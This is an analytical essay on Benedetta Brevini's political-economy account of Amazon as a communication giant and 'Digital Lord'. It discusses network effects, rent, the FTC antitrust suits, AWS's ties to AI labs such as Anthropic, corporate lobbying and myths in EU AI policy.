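# Benedetta Brevini on Big Tech power and Amazon as a communication giant

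## Brevini's approach and the Amazon book

Benedetta Brevini is an Italian media scholar and former journalist who studies the power of large technology companies. She works in the political economy of communication, which examines how ownership, markets and the state shape media and communication systems. She argues that a few companies hold both economic and political power because they control data, infrastructure and, increasingly, artificial intelligence (AI). She calls such a company a Digital Lord because it controls digital services much as a feudal lord controlled land. Her main case is Amazon. She and Lukasz Swiatek, a media lecturer in Sydney, wrote a short book about the company, *Amazon: Understanding a Global Communication Giant* (2020).

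### From public broadcasting to Big Tech

Brevini worked as a journalist in Milan, New York and London for CNBC, the Italian broadcaster RAI and the Guardian before she became an academic, according to LSE's *Professor Benedetta Brevini*. Her early research was on public media. In *Public Service Broadcasting Online* (2013) she compared five European countries to see how far the ideals of public broadcasting had survived the move to the internet. She also wrote about press ownership, most recently in *News Corp: Empire of Influence* (2024), which she co-wrote. In the Amazon book she applies her earlier questions about broadcasters and newspaper owners to a company that most people think of as a shop.

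A second line of her work, on the environment, runs from *Carbon Capitalism and Communication* (2017), which she edited with the sociologist Graham Murdock, through *Is AI Good for the Planet?* (2021) to the January 2026 article *Between Power and Nature*. In that article she calls Microsoft, OpenAI and Google Digital Lords, citing the conclusion of the Amazon book as the source of the name. She thus extends the idea from a retailer with a large computing business to the companies that build AI models.

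In that article, Brevini says she is an associate professor at the University of Sydney and a visiting professor at New York University. She had also announced a book to be published by Polity. *Benedetta Brevini*, a 2025 PublicSpaces conference biography, lists its title as *Communication Systems, Technology and the Climate Emergency*. She was still writing the book in January 2026.

### What a political economist asks about a bookshop

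Political economy began as the study of how societies produce and distribute wealth. Later writers added Marx's analysis of class, and the field turned into a critique of capitalism. Brevini sees its focus on power as its strength.

Amazon's first business, selling books online, is a good test of what Brevini's approach adds. A business historian would want to know how the founder, Jeff Bezos, chose the product and got ahead. Kassem (2024), in *Contextualizing Amazon's Growing Empire*, briefly describes how he chose it. Internet use was growing by 2,300 percent a year, and Bezos considered 20 possible products, from software to music. He settled on books, although other people had already opened online bookshops. An antitrust analyst who focuses on prices would ask the narrower question of whether Amazon's conduct made books more expensive, and would have little to object to if readers paid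 less.

In her 2026 article, Brevini lists four areas that a political economist of AI has to cover, and they apply nearly as well to Amazon's bookselling. The first is ownership, meaning who controls the website, the warehouses and, later, the reading device. The second is the state, whose tax and competition rules helped or hindered the company's growth. The third is labour, meaning how managers organise and supervise the people who pack the books. The fourth is the wider society, including the stories that make an unequal distribution of power look legitimate. She adds a fifth question, which she thinks her field has neglected, about the materials and energy that media systems use and the waste they leave.

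A small publisher that depends on one retailer for most of its sales may be in a weak position even while its readers pay low prices for paperbacks, and studying retail prices alone would not reveal this weakness.

In her introduction to the book, Brevini writes that markets are always "manufactured" by political and economic choices. She argues that Amazon became a giant because of decades of light regulation, weaker antitrust oversight and unequal distribution of wealth, with taxation first among the causes. She rejects the explanation that Amazon grew because it was "disruptive" and "innovative".

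The claim that lax rules explain Amazon's dominance goes too far. Cecilia Rikap's article *Amazon*, which has the same main title as the book, examines the company's financial statements, patents and scientific publications. Rikap is just as critical of Amazon, describing its growth as a form of predation, but finds that its power relies heavily on systematic innovation and on its capacity to centralise and analyse data. Other American booksellers also operated under much the same lax rules, so the rules alone cannot explain why Amazon outcompeted them. They may well explain why nobody stopped Amazon afterwards, and that weaker claim is easier to defend.

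### The book and its authors

Routledge published Brevini and Swiatek's hardback on 27 November 2020 with a copyright date of 2021, so scholars cite it under both years. The 84-page book belongs to the Global Media Giants series and has five parts: an introduction, economic, political and cultural profiles, and a conclusion. Calabrese and Rollins (2017) had already treated Amazon this way in *AMAZON.COM*, a 15-page chapter in a volume that the media scholar Janet Wasko edited with two colleagues.

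Brevini wrote the book with a co-author, though readers often credit all of it to her. The introduction carries her name alone, and her 2026 article lists her as sole author of the conclusion. She probably also wrote at least some of the economic profile, since she uses the phrase "As I argue in Chapter 2" in the introduction. Kassem credits her alone for a sentence on page 65 about a corporation that thrives where regulation is absent, and because the book is so short, that page may fall in the conclusion. There is no similar evidence of who wrote the political and cultural profiles, so both authors should be credited for those. The theory is Brevini's. In the introduction she sets out the four concepts on which the Digital Lord thesis depends: concentration, data extraction, rent and network effects.

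Brevini wrote the introduction during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. It begins with shoppers under lockdown turning to Amazon and with a small scandal over Bezos's $25 million relief fund for contract workers, which was also asking for public contributions. Reporters asked why a company worth $1 trillion needed donations. Amazon was calling its warehouse and delivery workers heroes, but Brevini writes that they had to choose between taking unpaid leave and continuing to come in, with two weeks of paid sick leave for anyone who tested positive.

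Meanwhile, Amazon hired 175,000 people, and Bezos's wealth grew by nearly $36 billion between March and June 2020. Brevini writes in one passage that Amazon's shares rose more than 20 percent in the first quarter, and in another that they rose 6 percent. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost about 15 percent over the same period. She compares this with Naomi Klein's account, in *The Shock Doctrine* (2007), of private companies that profit from large crises. She also points out that governments and central banks had to rescue the economy, as they had in 2008.

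The pandemic is weaker evidence for Brevini's historical claim than its place at the front of the book suggests, because a company that delivers goods to people's homes would have done well out of a lockdown under almost any tax or antitrust regime. The episode does illustrate people's dependence on Amazon, since customers needed the deliveries, many workers needed the wages, and neither group had much room to bargain.

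### Why call a retailer a communication company?

Brevini and Swiatek call Amazon a communication giant because it trades in media, both its own and other people's, and because its online services influence communication around the world. The table gives some idea of how much of Amazon's business fits this description. It breaks down the company's 2025 net sales of $716.9 billion, using *Segment Information*, a note to Amazon's annual accounts.

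| Line of business | Net sales, 2025 (US$ billion) | Share of total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online stores | 269.3 | 37.6% | Goods Amazon sells itself, among them books, music, games and videos |
| Third-party seller services | 172.2 | 24.0% | Commissions, delivery charges and other fees from outside merchants |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | 128.7 | 18.0% | Rented computing, storage and databases |
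| Advertising | 68.6 | 9.6% | Sponsored, display and video advertisements |
| Subscriptions | 49.6 | 6.9% | Prime membership; video, music, audiobook and e-book subscriptions |
| Physical stores | 22.6 | 3.1% | Goods that customers pick out in a shop |
| Other | 5.9 | 0.8% | Healthcare, shipping services, some video licensing and other items |

Video is the part of Amazon that most obviously resembles a media company. Amazon produces films and series, offers live sport and owns the live-streaming site Twitch, so it decides what to commission and what to show viewers. Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts what video earns, because Prime members pay one fee for both streaming and fast delivery. This bundle gives Amazon an advantage over companies that sell only streaming, which have to justify the cost of a series by the viewers it brings in. Amazon can also count the shoppers who keep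 their membership.

In publishing, Amazon sells printed books and e-books, makes the Kindle reader and runs programmes that let authors and independent publishers release their own work. It can therefore set terms at several points between writer and reader. It is harder to establish whether this changes what people write. Davis begins *Five Processes in the Platformisation of Cultural Production* with the literary scholar Mark McGurl's question of whether Amazon is now "the driving force of American literary history", which cannot be determined from sales figures.

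Besides the Kindle, Amazon's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the American securities regulator, lists Fire tablets and televisions, Echo speakers, Ring and Blink cameras and eero routers. These devices matter because whoever makes the speaker or the television menu can choose which music or video service comes up first. They can also yield information about life at home. In The MIT Press Reader's interview *How Amazon Branded Convenience and Normalized Monopoly*, Emily West, who wrote a book about the company, said that Amazon knows what people buy and search for and can relate this to their domestic habits and taste in entertainment.

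Advertisers pay for that knowledge. Amazon's advertising sales rose from $46.9 billion in 2023 to $68.6 billion in 2025, and were $19.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). Amazon controls visibility here because it decides which places on the page are for sale. Publishers and authors also buy these ads, so a novelist can release a book through Amazon and then pay Amazon again to promote it to readers.

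Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents computing power to start-ups, companies, universities and government agencies. In 2025 it brought in 18 percent of Amazon's sales but 57 percent of its operating income ($45.6 billion of $80.0 billion). Its share of operating income has grown since. For the third quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported AWS sales of $46.0 billion, up 39 percent in a year, and AWS operating income of $17.8 billion, out of $28.1 billion for the whole company. AWS also sells access to other companies' AI models through a service called Bedrock, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Amazon decides which models to offer there, much as it decides what to stock in its shop.

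Keeping this position is expensive. D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that the chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects capital spending of $220 billion in 2026, largely on AI data centres, up from $128 billion the year before. Few companies can spend on that scale. One is Google's parent, Alphabet, which spent more than $51 billion on property and equipment in a single quarter.

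Amazon still makes most of its sales as a retailer. Its stores and its services to outside sellers made up about 65 percent of the total in 2025, while advertising and subscriptions together made up about 16 percent, and part of that paid for parcel delivery. The case for calling it a communication giant therefore depends heavily on its cloud business. Political economists of communication have a reason to include the cloud, since they count cables, servers and data centres as parts of a communication system. But a company that rents out servers does not edit what its customers publish. It can set prices and refuse service, which is a different kind of power from a newspaper owner's, and many of its customers use the servers for payrolls and stock control.

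Amazon names publishers, producers and distributors of media "of all types" among its competitors, alongside grocers and healthcare providers, so it seems fair to call it a communication company, among other things. Brevini and Swiatek's label is useful mainly because it draws attention to businesses that the word "retailer" leaves out.

### Terms

*Concentration* means control of a market or a resource by a few firms. A *network effect* occurs when a service becomes more valuable as more people use it. The effect can be direct, as when each new member of a messaging service gives the others one more person to write to, or indirect, as when shoppers attract sellers, whose goods attract more shoppers. *Data extraction* means collecting data about the people and firms that use a service and turning it into a business asset. In economics, *rent* is income from controlling something others need,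 beyond payment for labour or necessary capital. Brevini takes this idea from Adam Smith, who used land as the example, and from the economist Mariana Mazzucato.

*Super capitalism* is Brevini's term for today's largely unregulated capitalism, in which monopolies direct the development of technology. *Cloud infrastructure* is the data centres, computers and software that firms and governments rent instead of owning. A *technological myth* is a widely shared story about a technology's promise that makes its present form and ownership seem inevitable. Brevini has written about such myths about AI. *Platform power* is the term the political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen use for the political influence a company gains from the loyalty of consumers who rely on it.

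## How Amazon gains and keeps economic power

The central hypothesis of Brevini and Swiatek's book is that Amazon has become both a global communication giant and a Digital Lord. In her introduction, Brevini lists four concepts behind this claim: network effects, concentration, data extraction and rent. They are easier to follow as a chain, in that order. Each step makes the next one easier, and the rent pays for the cycle to repeat.

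### From shoppers to rent

Shoppers and sellers attract each other to Amazon, and this network effect leads to concentration because smaller services then find it harder to compete. Action Network's *Tell the FTC and Your State Attorney General*, a campaign letter from late 2026, estimates Amazon's share of US online sales at 37.6 percent. Rikap put its share of online retail at almost 40 percent before the pandemic. The two estimates may not cover the same sales, but they suggest that Amazon has kept a large share for years without adding much to it.

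Amazon also learns a great deal from the many purchases it handles. Rikap explains that earlier big retailers knew what they had sold but could not follow individual customers. Amazon can, and it also knows what outside merchants can supply and at what price. It uses this information to recommend and rank goods, and to choose products to sell itself after another merchant has taken the risk of trying them. Good recommendations bring shoppers back, so data extraction also strengthens the network effect.

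Amazon earns rent by charging sellers who cannot reach these shoppers anywhere else. In *Monopoly Capital in the time of digital platforms* (2022), Coveri, Cozza and Guarascio cite an estimate that Amazon's commissions, advertising charges and delivery fees had grown to roughly 30 percent of sellers' revenue. Some of that pays for services such as storing and delivering parcels, so not all of it is rent. Amazon can spend the rest on lower prices or faster delivery, which attract more shoppers.

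Rikap illustrates the chain with an example from the legal scholar Lina Khan. Amazon shipped so many parcels that it could get discounts of up to 70 percent from carriers such as UPS and FedEx. The carriers made up the loss by charging their other customers more. Amazon then offered its own storage and delivery service to competing merchants, whose shipping costs had risen because of Amazon's discounts.

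### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. A seller must choose one marketplace and earns $0.10, before any fee, for every buyer it reaches. Amazon reaches 1,000,000 buyers, worth $100,000 to the seller. A rival that charges nothing reaches 100,000, worth $10,000. The seller will pay Amazon up to the difference:

maximum fee = $0.10 × (Amazon's buyers − the rival's buyers) = $90,000

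If serving the seller costs Amazon $5,000, including a normal return on the capital it needs, up to $85,000 of the fee is rent.

If 400,000 of Amazon's buyers also start using the rival, the rival reaches 500,000 buyers, worth $50,000. The maximum fee falls to $50,000 and the maximum rent to $45,000, even though Amazon has kept all its customers and its service is as good as before.

Listing on both sites would not help the seller much. Even if the seller already reached the rival's 500,000 buyers, it would still pay up to $60,000 to reach the 600,000 who shop only on Amazon. Amazon's power over sellers therefore depends on how many buyers shop only there, and a large market share is only a rough guide to that number. Prime members have a reason not to look elsewhere because they have already paid for a year of fast delivery.

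The example leaves out how Amazon came to have a million buyers. Amazon may have won them with better service, in which case the rent is partly a reward for past effort. The example also gives only the most Amazon could charge sellers, and it may charge less if it wants more of them.

### Lords, estates and serfs

In the feudal comparison, the marketplace is the estate, and the sellers are the serfs who work it and hand over part of what they produce. It fits in some ways. Amazon owns the marketplace, writes the rules, ranks the listings and settles many of the disputes. Sellers pay for access even on days when Amazon does nothing for them.

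The comparison with feudalism fits badly in other respects. Serfs were bound to the land by law, usually from birth, and their lord could hold court over them and use force. An Amazon seller can close its account at any time, even if that would ruin the business. But a seller may have less security than a serf did, because Amazon can suspend sellers, while custom often protected a serf's right to a plot. Amazon's warehouse workers do not resemble serfs at all, since they work for wages and can quit, as in any capitalist firm.

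Some writers mean the comparison with feudalism literally. The economist Yanis Varoufakis argues in *Technofeudalism* (2023) that rent has displaced profit and that capitalism is already over. The technology critic Evgeny Morozov had attacked this line of thought in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* (2022), an essay in New Left Review. He mainly argues that capitalists have always taken wealth through political power and dispossession as well as through the market, so finding these practices today does not show a return to feudalism. He adds that technology companies, unlike idle landlords, invest heavily and produce things people use.

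The economist Cédric Durand, whom Morozov had criticized, replied in the same journal with *Scouting Capital's Frontiers* (2022). He argues that even heavy investment can be a way for a company to capture what others produce and make it harder for them to leave.

Morozov is more convincing about capitalism, since few medieval lords invested their dues in anything comparable to Amazon's data centres. But Durand is right that a company can both invest and collect rent, and Brevini's analysis requires only that. She calls the present system super capitalism and describes Amazon as embedded in capitalist systems, so she does not seem to think that capitalism has ended. "Digital Lord" is a vivid name for a company that collects rent, but her analysis does not depend on it.

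### Weak rules or innovation?

Brevini treats weak regulation and innovation as rival explanations of Amazon's rise, but Rikap's study suggests that the two worked together. Rikap used software to group phrases that often appeared together in the patents Amazon had obtained by February 2018. Until 2004, the patents were mostly about searching for goods and recommending them. Advertising, the Kindle and stock control followed, and machine learning became prominent after 2012. Between 1998 and 2007, Amazon obtained about two patents a year that contained common data-related phrases. In 2017 alone, it obtained 312. This record makes it hard to argue that innovation had little to do with Amazon's power.

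Rikap also found that by 2018 Amazon had published papers with almost 600 organisations, many of them universities. But other companies co-owned only 13 of Amazon's 10,243 patents, and the institutions that wrote papers with Amazon did not share its patents. Rikap concludes that Amazon takes the value of knowledge that others help to create, and calls this predation. That term is stronger than the evidence supports, because many joint papers contain nothing that could be patented, and a university may get money or data in return. Showing predation would require tracing particular inventions from a shared project to a patent that Amazon alone owns.

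The same study offers an explanation for Amazon's years of tiny profits. Accountants treat research as a cost, so a company that spends heavily on it looks less profitable than it is. When Rikap added back Amazon's spending on "technology and content", the company's margin was positive in every year from 2002 to 2018. This overstates the margin because that category also includes much of the cost of running the cloud business. Still, research spending did lower Amazon's reported profits, which helps explain why regulators who looked for high profits saw little to worry about.

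Rikap's account also suggests that regulation was not weak in every area. From 1995, international agreements made patents and copyrights stronger and easier to enforce abroad. This gave companies like Amazon more legal protection at a time when, according to Brevini, governments were leaving markets alone. Governments were strict about intellectual property while they were lenient about tax and competition. Coveri and colleagues cite an earlier example, a US law of 1991 that, in their account, opened a publicly funded network to business. Both examples support Brevini's claim that political choices create markets, but they fit less well with her phrase "laissez-faire".

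Tax shows how closely the two explanations are connected. A company can move a patent to a low-tax country far more easily than a warehouse, so patents from its research also help to lower its tax bill. Coveri and colleagues note that Amazon's European business had sales of €44 billion in 2020 and paid no corporation tax in Luxembourg, where it has its headquarters. These figures alone do not prove avoidance, since companies pay corporation tax on profits, not sales.

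Coveri and colleagues include people and governments in their account of Amazon's power. They take the idea of "control" from Stephen Hymer and Keith Cowling, two economists who studied multinational corporations, and apply it to Amazon using published figures and earlier research. In their view, a large firm plans the work of companies it does not own, so its share of any one market understates its power. Amazon exerts this control over suppliers by tying valuable services together. In December 2021, Italy's competition authority fined Amazon nearly $1.3 billion, accusing it of withholding the Prime label from sellers who did not use its delivery service.

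Brevini's four concepts cover labour less well than any other part of their account. Amazon monitors warehouse workers closely, opposes unions and uses outside delivery firms whose staff often earn less. On Mechanical Turk, its marketplace for small online tasks, one study they cite found median earnings of about $2 an hour, with only 4.2 percent of workers making more than the US federal minimum wage. Low pay can fund low prices, which attract shoppers and start the chain again. Governments want the jobs a new warehouse brings, so Amazon can put pressure on them by threatening to build it somewhere else.

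The weakness of the "control" framework is that almost anything can count as evidence for it. Independent merchants' share of the goods sold on Amazon rose to 62 percent in 2020. Coveri and colleagues write that this can be reconciled with Amazon's dominance only if it is read as growing power over the merchants. But it could also mean that many merchants did well there. Rising fees would be better evidence of Amazon's power if merchants stayed, the service had not improved to match, and the merchants had nowhere comparable to sell.

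The share-price gains in Brevini's introduction are even weaker evidence, because shares rise when investors expect more profit, whether from market power, lower costs or a lockdown. Her figures for these gains are also inconsistent.

### The American monopoly case

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, and a group of states sued Amazon in September 2023. They accuse it of inflating prices on and off its site, overcharging sellers and stifling competition. A court has since let the case go ahead (Fortune, 2024) and may soon have to decide how much of Amazon's economic power is lawful.

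The central allegation is that Amazon discourages sellers from offering lower prices elsewhere. According to Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*, the FTC argues that until 2019 Amazon's contracts banned sellers from doing so, and that since 2015 Amazon has removed sellers from the "Buy Box", the main route to a sale on a product page, when it finds the same item cheaper on another site. The FTC and the states estimate the cost to American consumers at more than $11 billion a year. Amazon says its pricing rules are about customer trust.

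The invented marketplace shows why such a rule would matter. A seller on the free rival could use the saved fee to lower its price. More of Amazon's buyers would then try the rival, which would reduce the fee Amazon could charge. But if sellers lose most of their Amazon sales whenever they charge less elsewhere, few will do so, and the rival will gain very little from charging no fee.

Judge John Chun will hear the case in Seattle without a jury. The trial is due to start on 29 March 2027, according to MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* (2025). On 16 October 2026 Amazon asked Chun to dismiss part of the case. The two sides answered each other's motions on 25 November, and their replies are due on 23 December. The trial may start later. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over whether a delay in a Californian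 case against Amazon should also delay the federal one.

The FTC has brought a separate consumer protection suit over advertising. Many of Amazon's advertisers bid for space in what the company called a second-price auction, in which the winner pays roughly the next-highest bid. PPC Land reports that the FTC and 22 states allege that for seven years Amazon overrode the results and charged winners their full bid close to 80 percent of the time. Amazon replies that the cost of a click stayed flat in real terms and that its pricing system saved advertisers more than $8 billion. If the allegation is true, advertisers were paying a rent they could not see. They may stay anyway, as an analyst told Retail Dive that Amazon is "incredibly hard to walk away from".

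These suits show that American antitrust oversight has become more active since Brevini wrote her introduction, but also that it is slow. Three and a half years will have passed between the monopoly complaint and the trial, and sellers say that Amazon's fees and policies have got worse in the meantime (Knox, 2026, *Amazon's Monopoly Problem Is Growing*). Slow enforcement is a good explanation of how Amazon has kept its power, however it first gained it.

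### Clouds and AI labs

Direct network effects are weak in the cloud, because a hospital that rents servers gains little when a bank rents them too. Concentration comes mainly from the cost of building data centres and the difficulty of moving customers' data and software elsewhere. Coveri and colleagues put Amazon's share of the world cloud market at about a third in 2021. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, put it at about 29 percent in the third quarter of 2025, ahead of Microsoft at 20 percent and Google at 13 percent. These three companies form an oligopoly and compete for the largest customers.

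Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one of those tenants. When it sold shares to the public in November 2026, it had to publish its dealings with Amazon in detail. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, describes a company that depends on Amazon in several ways at once:

- Anthropic must pay Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing capacity.
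- Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic, a stake worth about $161 billion at the offer price. It had put in about $18 billion, and notes that it can convert into shares under certain conditions could raise its holding to 23.6 percent.
- Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude through their cloud marketplaces and keep a fee. These sales made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023.
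- The arrangements give the cloud companies a view of Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, although Amazon and Google sell competing models.

Data extraction and something like rent are visible here. Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals as FTC chair, said the stakes create deep conflicts of interest. Anthropic warns investors that its cloud suppliers may put their own computing needs first.

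It is unclear how much of the $110 billion is economic rent, since Amazon has to buy chips, buildings and electricity to earn it. AWS's operating income was about 39% of its sales in the third quarter of 2026. That is a high margin, but some of it is an ordinary return on an enormous investment.

An earlier deal is better evidence of Amazon's bargaining power. In April 2026 Amazon invested another $5 billion in Anthropic at a valuation of $350 billion, even though other investors had offered to invest at more than $800 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic probably accepted the lower valuation because Amazon could supply computing capacity as well as cash.

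Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, reports that Anthropic has spending commitments of more than $895 billion, mostly for infrastructure, of which about $448 billion falls due before the end of 2030. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use and have no long-term contract. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but growth slowed and the company returned to an operating loss. If demand fell, Anthropic would still have to pay its suppliers.

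Several things limit Amazon's power over Anthropic. Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no vote, and the seven founders keep control through a special share. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It also divides its cloud spending among three providers, each of which risks losing work to the other two. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, lists minimum commitments of $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft.

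Amazon would also probably lose some customers if Anthropic left. Its own Nova models compete with Claude, but Amazon says more than 100,000 organisations run Claude through its Bedrock service.

The leading AI labs are therefore both dependent and newly powerful. In *Between Power and Nature*, her January 2026 article, Brevini counts OpenAI as a Digital Lord, and Anthropic probably has some power over companies that build their products on Claude. Labs in this position resemble feudal vassals, who held land from a greater lord and ruled the people on it. Some vassals held land from several lords and played them off against each other, much as Anthropic can with its three suppliers. A new lab with little cash and only one company willing to rent it enough chips would be in a far weaker position, much closer to that of the seller who has to choose Amazon.

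## How economic power becomes political power

Amazon's wealth lets it influence governments by paying lobbyists and experts, renting governments computing power that they come to rely on, and helping to shape what officials and the public believe about technology. Brevini has studied the last of these most closely. In Culpepper and Thelen's rival theory of platform power, Amazon's customers matter more than its lobbyists.

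### Lobbyists and experts

In *Creating the Technological Saviour* (2021), a chapter on European AI policy, Brevini writes that "extremely effective" lobbying by companies such as Alphabet and Amazon fuels official optimism about AI. She calls the result "the privatisation of public policy", meaning that strategic decisions about AI move from governments to company boardrooms.

Amazon lobbies heavily. In May 2026 it was declaring €9 million a year for lobbying EU institutions, up from €1.75 million in 2020, according to LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026). Part of that rise is probably better reporting, since Amazon raised its declared figure from €2.75 million to €5 million after watchdog groups complained (Kroet, 2024, *Amazon's EU lobbying spend hits €5M*). The EU register is voluntary and carries no fines, so the true sum could be higher.

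American records are more reliable because federal law requires them. Amazon's *2025 U.S. Political Engagement Policy and Statement* reports about $17.73 million for federal lobbying in 2025 and $9.66 million for government relations in the states and Washington, D.C. The total is roughly $1 for every $26,000 of sales, so even a minor change in the law could repay the spending. Quiver Quantitative, a financial data site, lists another $4.38 million of federal lobbying for the first quarter of 2026, close to the quarterly average for 2025. Meta spent $7.1 million in the same quarter, according to Fortune (2026).

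Amazon also gave $375,000 each to the Democratic and Republican governors' associations, and $155,000 each to the two parties' associations of state attorneys general. It seems to want access to whoever holds office. Some attorneys general are suing Amazon alongside the FTC, and they have not dropped the case.

These records show how much effort companies put into lobbying but give little evidence of whether it succeeds. Companies often lobby hardest when they feel threatened, so a rising budget can be a sign of weakness. In February 2024 the European Parliament withdrew the entry badges of 14 Amazon lobbyists because the company had failed to attend hearings and factory visits about working conditions. Amazon kept meeting members, and Euronews (2025) found 19 meetings listed as taking place inside the Parliament. In the first half of 2025 Amazon also met European Commission officials more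 often than the other big technology companies, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025). Amazon clearly had access, but the meetings alone do not establish that it won concessions.

Brevini adds that industry pays for much of the academic work on AI policy. In The Syllabus interview *Benedetta Brevini on the AI sublime bubble*, she says this is why European academics' papers resemble Google's, with their focus on "the ethics of AI, and nothing else". She names no academics there, but in her chapter she reports that Google paid for research at British universities, Facebook gave the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million for AI ethics, and Amazon co-funded an American government programme on fairness in AI.

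SOMO's *Feeling pressure, Amazon ramps up its EU lobbying* reports similar payments in competition economics, where Amazon has more at stake. Amazon funds the Toulouse School of Economics and a competition programme in Florence. It also paid for a paper that argued against European and Italian investigations of its marketplace. The paper's authors openly said they wanted to include Amazon's perspective.

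Such funding gives a company the opportunity to influence research, but Amazon may have chosen economists who already agreed with it. To show that the funding influenced their research, someone would have to compare funded researchers with similar unfunded ones, or find researchers who changed their conclusions after receiving the money.

### Governments as cloud customers

Brevini says less about governments that rely on company infrastructure, though she complains that myths about AI distract people from who owns it. In *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) cite other research to argue that a company that provides public services comes to look indispensable and can then press its preferences on the people who write the rules.

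The US government both buys from Amazon and regulates it. In a Pentagon cloud programme called JWCC, Amazon competes with Google, Microsoft and Oracle for up to $9 billion of work, according to Legis1, a political data service. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, made an agreement with Amazon's cloud business, AWS. It offers agencies up to $1 billion in savings on cloud services, modernisation and training until the end of 2028, Legis1 reports. The savings make it cheaper for agencies to move to AWS, and may make it harder for them to leave once they have rebuilt their software and trained their staff there.

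This is evidence that the government relies on Amazon, but not yet that Amazon influences the government. A month after that agreement, the FTC won a $2.5 billion settlement from Amazon over deceptive Prime sign-ups. The government's need for servers did not stop that case or the monopoly suit. Lobbying has not guaranteed Amazon government work either. Fortune (2018) reported record lobbying by Amazon while it was competing for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, which Microsoft won the following year. The Pentagon later cancelled that contract and split the work among four companies.

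Dependence could also work less visibly, because officials who cannot imagine running their department without AWS might drop an idea before anyone proposes it. Internal papers in which officials weighed a new rule against the risk of losing a supplier would be good evidence of this, but contract values would not. Still, the two sides do not need each other equally. AWS's sales in a single quarter are about five times JWCC's spending ceiling, so losing that work would have little effect on the company, while an agency might struggle to move to another supplier.

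### Customers who vote

Culpepper and Thelen (2019), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, accept that technology companies lobby heavily but doubt that lobbying is their main source of influence. They argue that politicians hesitate to interfere with a service that voters use every day. Politicians can imagine the complaints if next-day delivery stopped, so nobody has to threaten them. Platform power therefore requires people to both depend on a company and feel affection for it, unlike an electricity company, which they only depend on, or Lego, which they only love.

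Customers' support can also weaken or disappear when people see that a company's interests conflict with their own, or when they start to think as citizens instead of consumers. In Denmark, a union successfully campaigned against Uber with comic videos about tax and the welfare state. Culpepper and Thelen expect courts and competition authorities to be the biggest danger to platforms, because these bodies are less exposed to public opinion than elected politicians.

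Culpepper and Thelen's main Amazon example only partly fits their theory. When California moved to tax online sales, Amazon put millions of dollars into a referendum campaign, then dropped it in return for a year's delay of the tax. They would expect a popular company to take its case to voters. But Amazon's slogan, "More Jobs Not Taxes", appealed to the value of its investment, an older kind of business influence, rather than to people's love of cheap shopping. After New York passed a similar tax, Amazon turned to a pro-business group that works with state legislators, which is close to ordinary lobbying.

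The two explanations lead to different predictions, which researchers could check.

| What to look at | If lobbying matters most | If customers' loyalty matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure rules, such as technical standards for the cloud | Amazon does well because few others are watching | Amazon has no special advantage |
| Rules that would make Prime slower or dearer | Amazon's success depends on its money and access | Politicians hold back even if Amazon lobbies little |
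| A scandal that costs Amazon public trust | Little changes while the lobbying continues | New rules follow, even if sales hold up |
| Companies that lobby as much but have no popular following | They win similar concessions | They win less |

LobbyControl reports that the European Commission has recently proposed looser rules for chemicals and pesticides as well as for technology. Few voters feel loyal to pesticide makers, so this is some evidence against loyalty as the main explanation. It does not prove that lobbying worked, because the Commission has its own reasons for wanting European industry to be more competitive.

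Customer loyalty also explains less of Amazon's political power as its profits shift towards AWS. Few people know which websites run on AWS, so it has no large group of loyal users it could mobilise. Amazon's US lobbying in early 2026 covered cloud computing in a draft intelligence bill, which hardly any Prime members will have heard of. If Amazon succeeds on such issues, lobbying or the government's dependence on the company is a more likely reason than popularity.

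### Three myths in European AI policy

In chapter 9 of Verdegem's *AI for Everyone?* (2021), a collection of critical essays, Brevini explains how companies benefit from public beliefs. She read the papers in which the EU worked out its AI strategy between 2018 and 2020. They include a declaration by European governments, two Commission communications from April and December 2018, two 2019 reports by a Commission-appointed expert group, and a Commission White Paper from February 2020.

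Her method is a critical reading guided by theories of myth. From the French critic Roland Barthes she takes the idea that myths make existing power look like common sense. The Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci helps her explain how an elite's values become everybody's. From the Canadian sociologist Vincent Mosco she takes the observation that people greet each new technology with the same grand promises and forget what they said about the last one. She then quotes passages that illustrate three myths:

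- **AI will solve the biggest problems of humanity and capitalism.** The Commission wrote that AI was helping to treat chronic diseases, reduce road deaths and fight climate change, and compared it to the steam engine and electricity.
- **AI is urgent and inevitable.** European industry "cannot miss the train", and the EU must "better prepare our society for AI".
- **AI will surpass human intelligence.** Brevini infers this from statements that AI will transform work and society, and from a passage about algorithms that classify objects more accurately than people do.

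The third myth has the weakest support. Classifying objects better than people do falls far short of being more intelligent than they are, and the Commission's own definition of AI refers to "specific goals" and "some degree of autonomy". Brevini also gives no rule for choosing her passages and does not count how often such passages occur, so readers cannot tell how representative they are of the documents.

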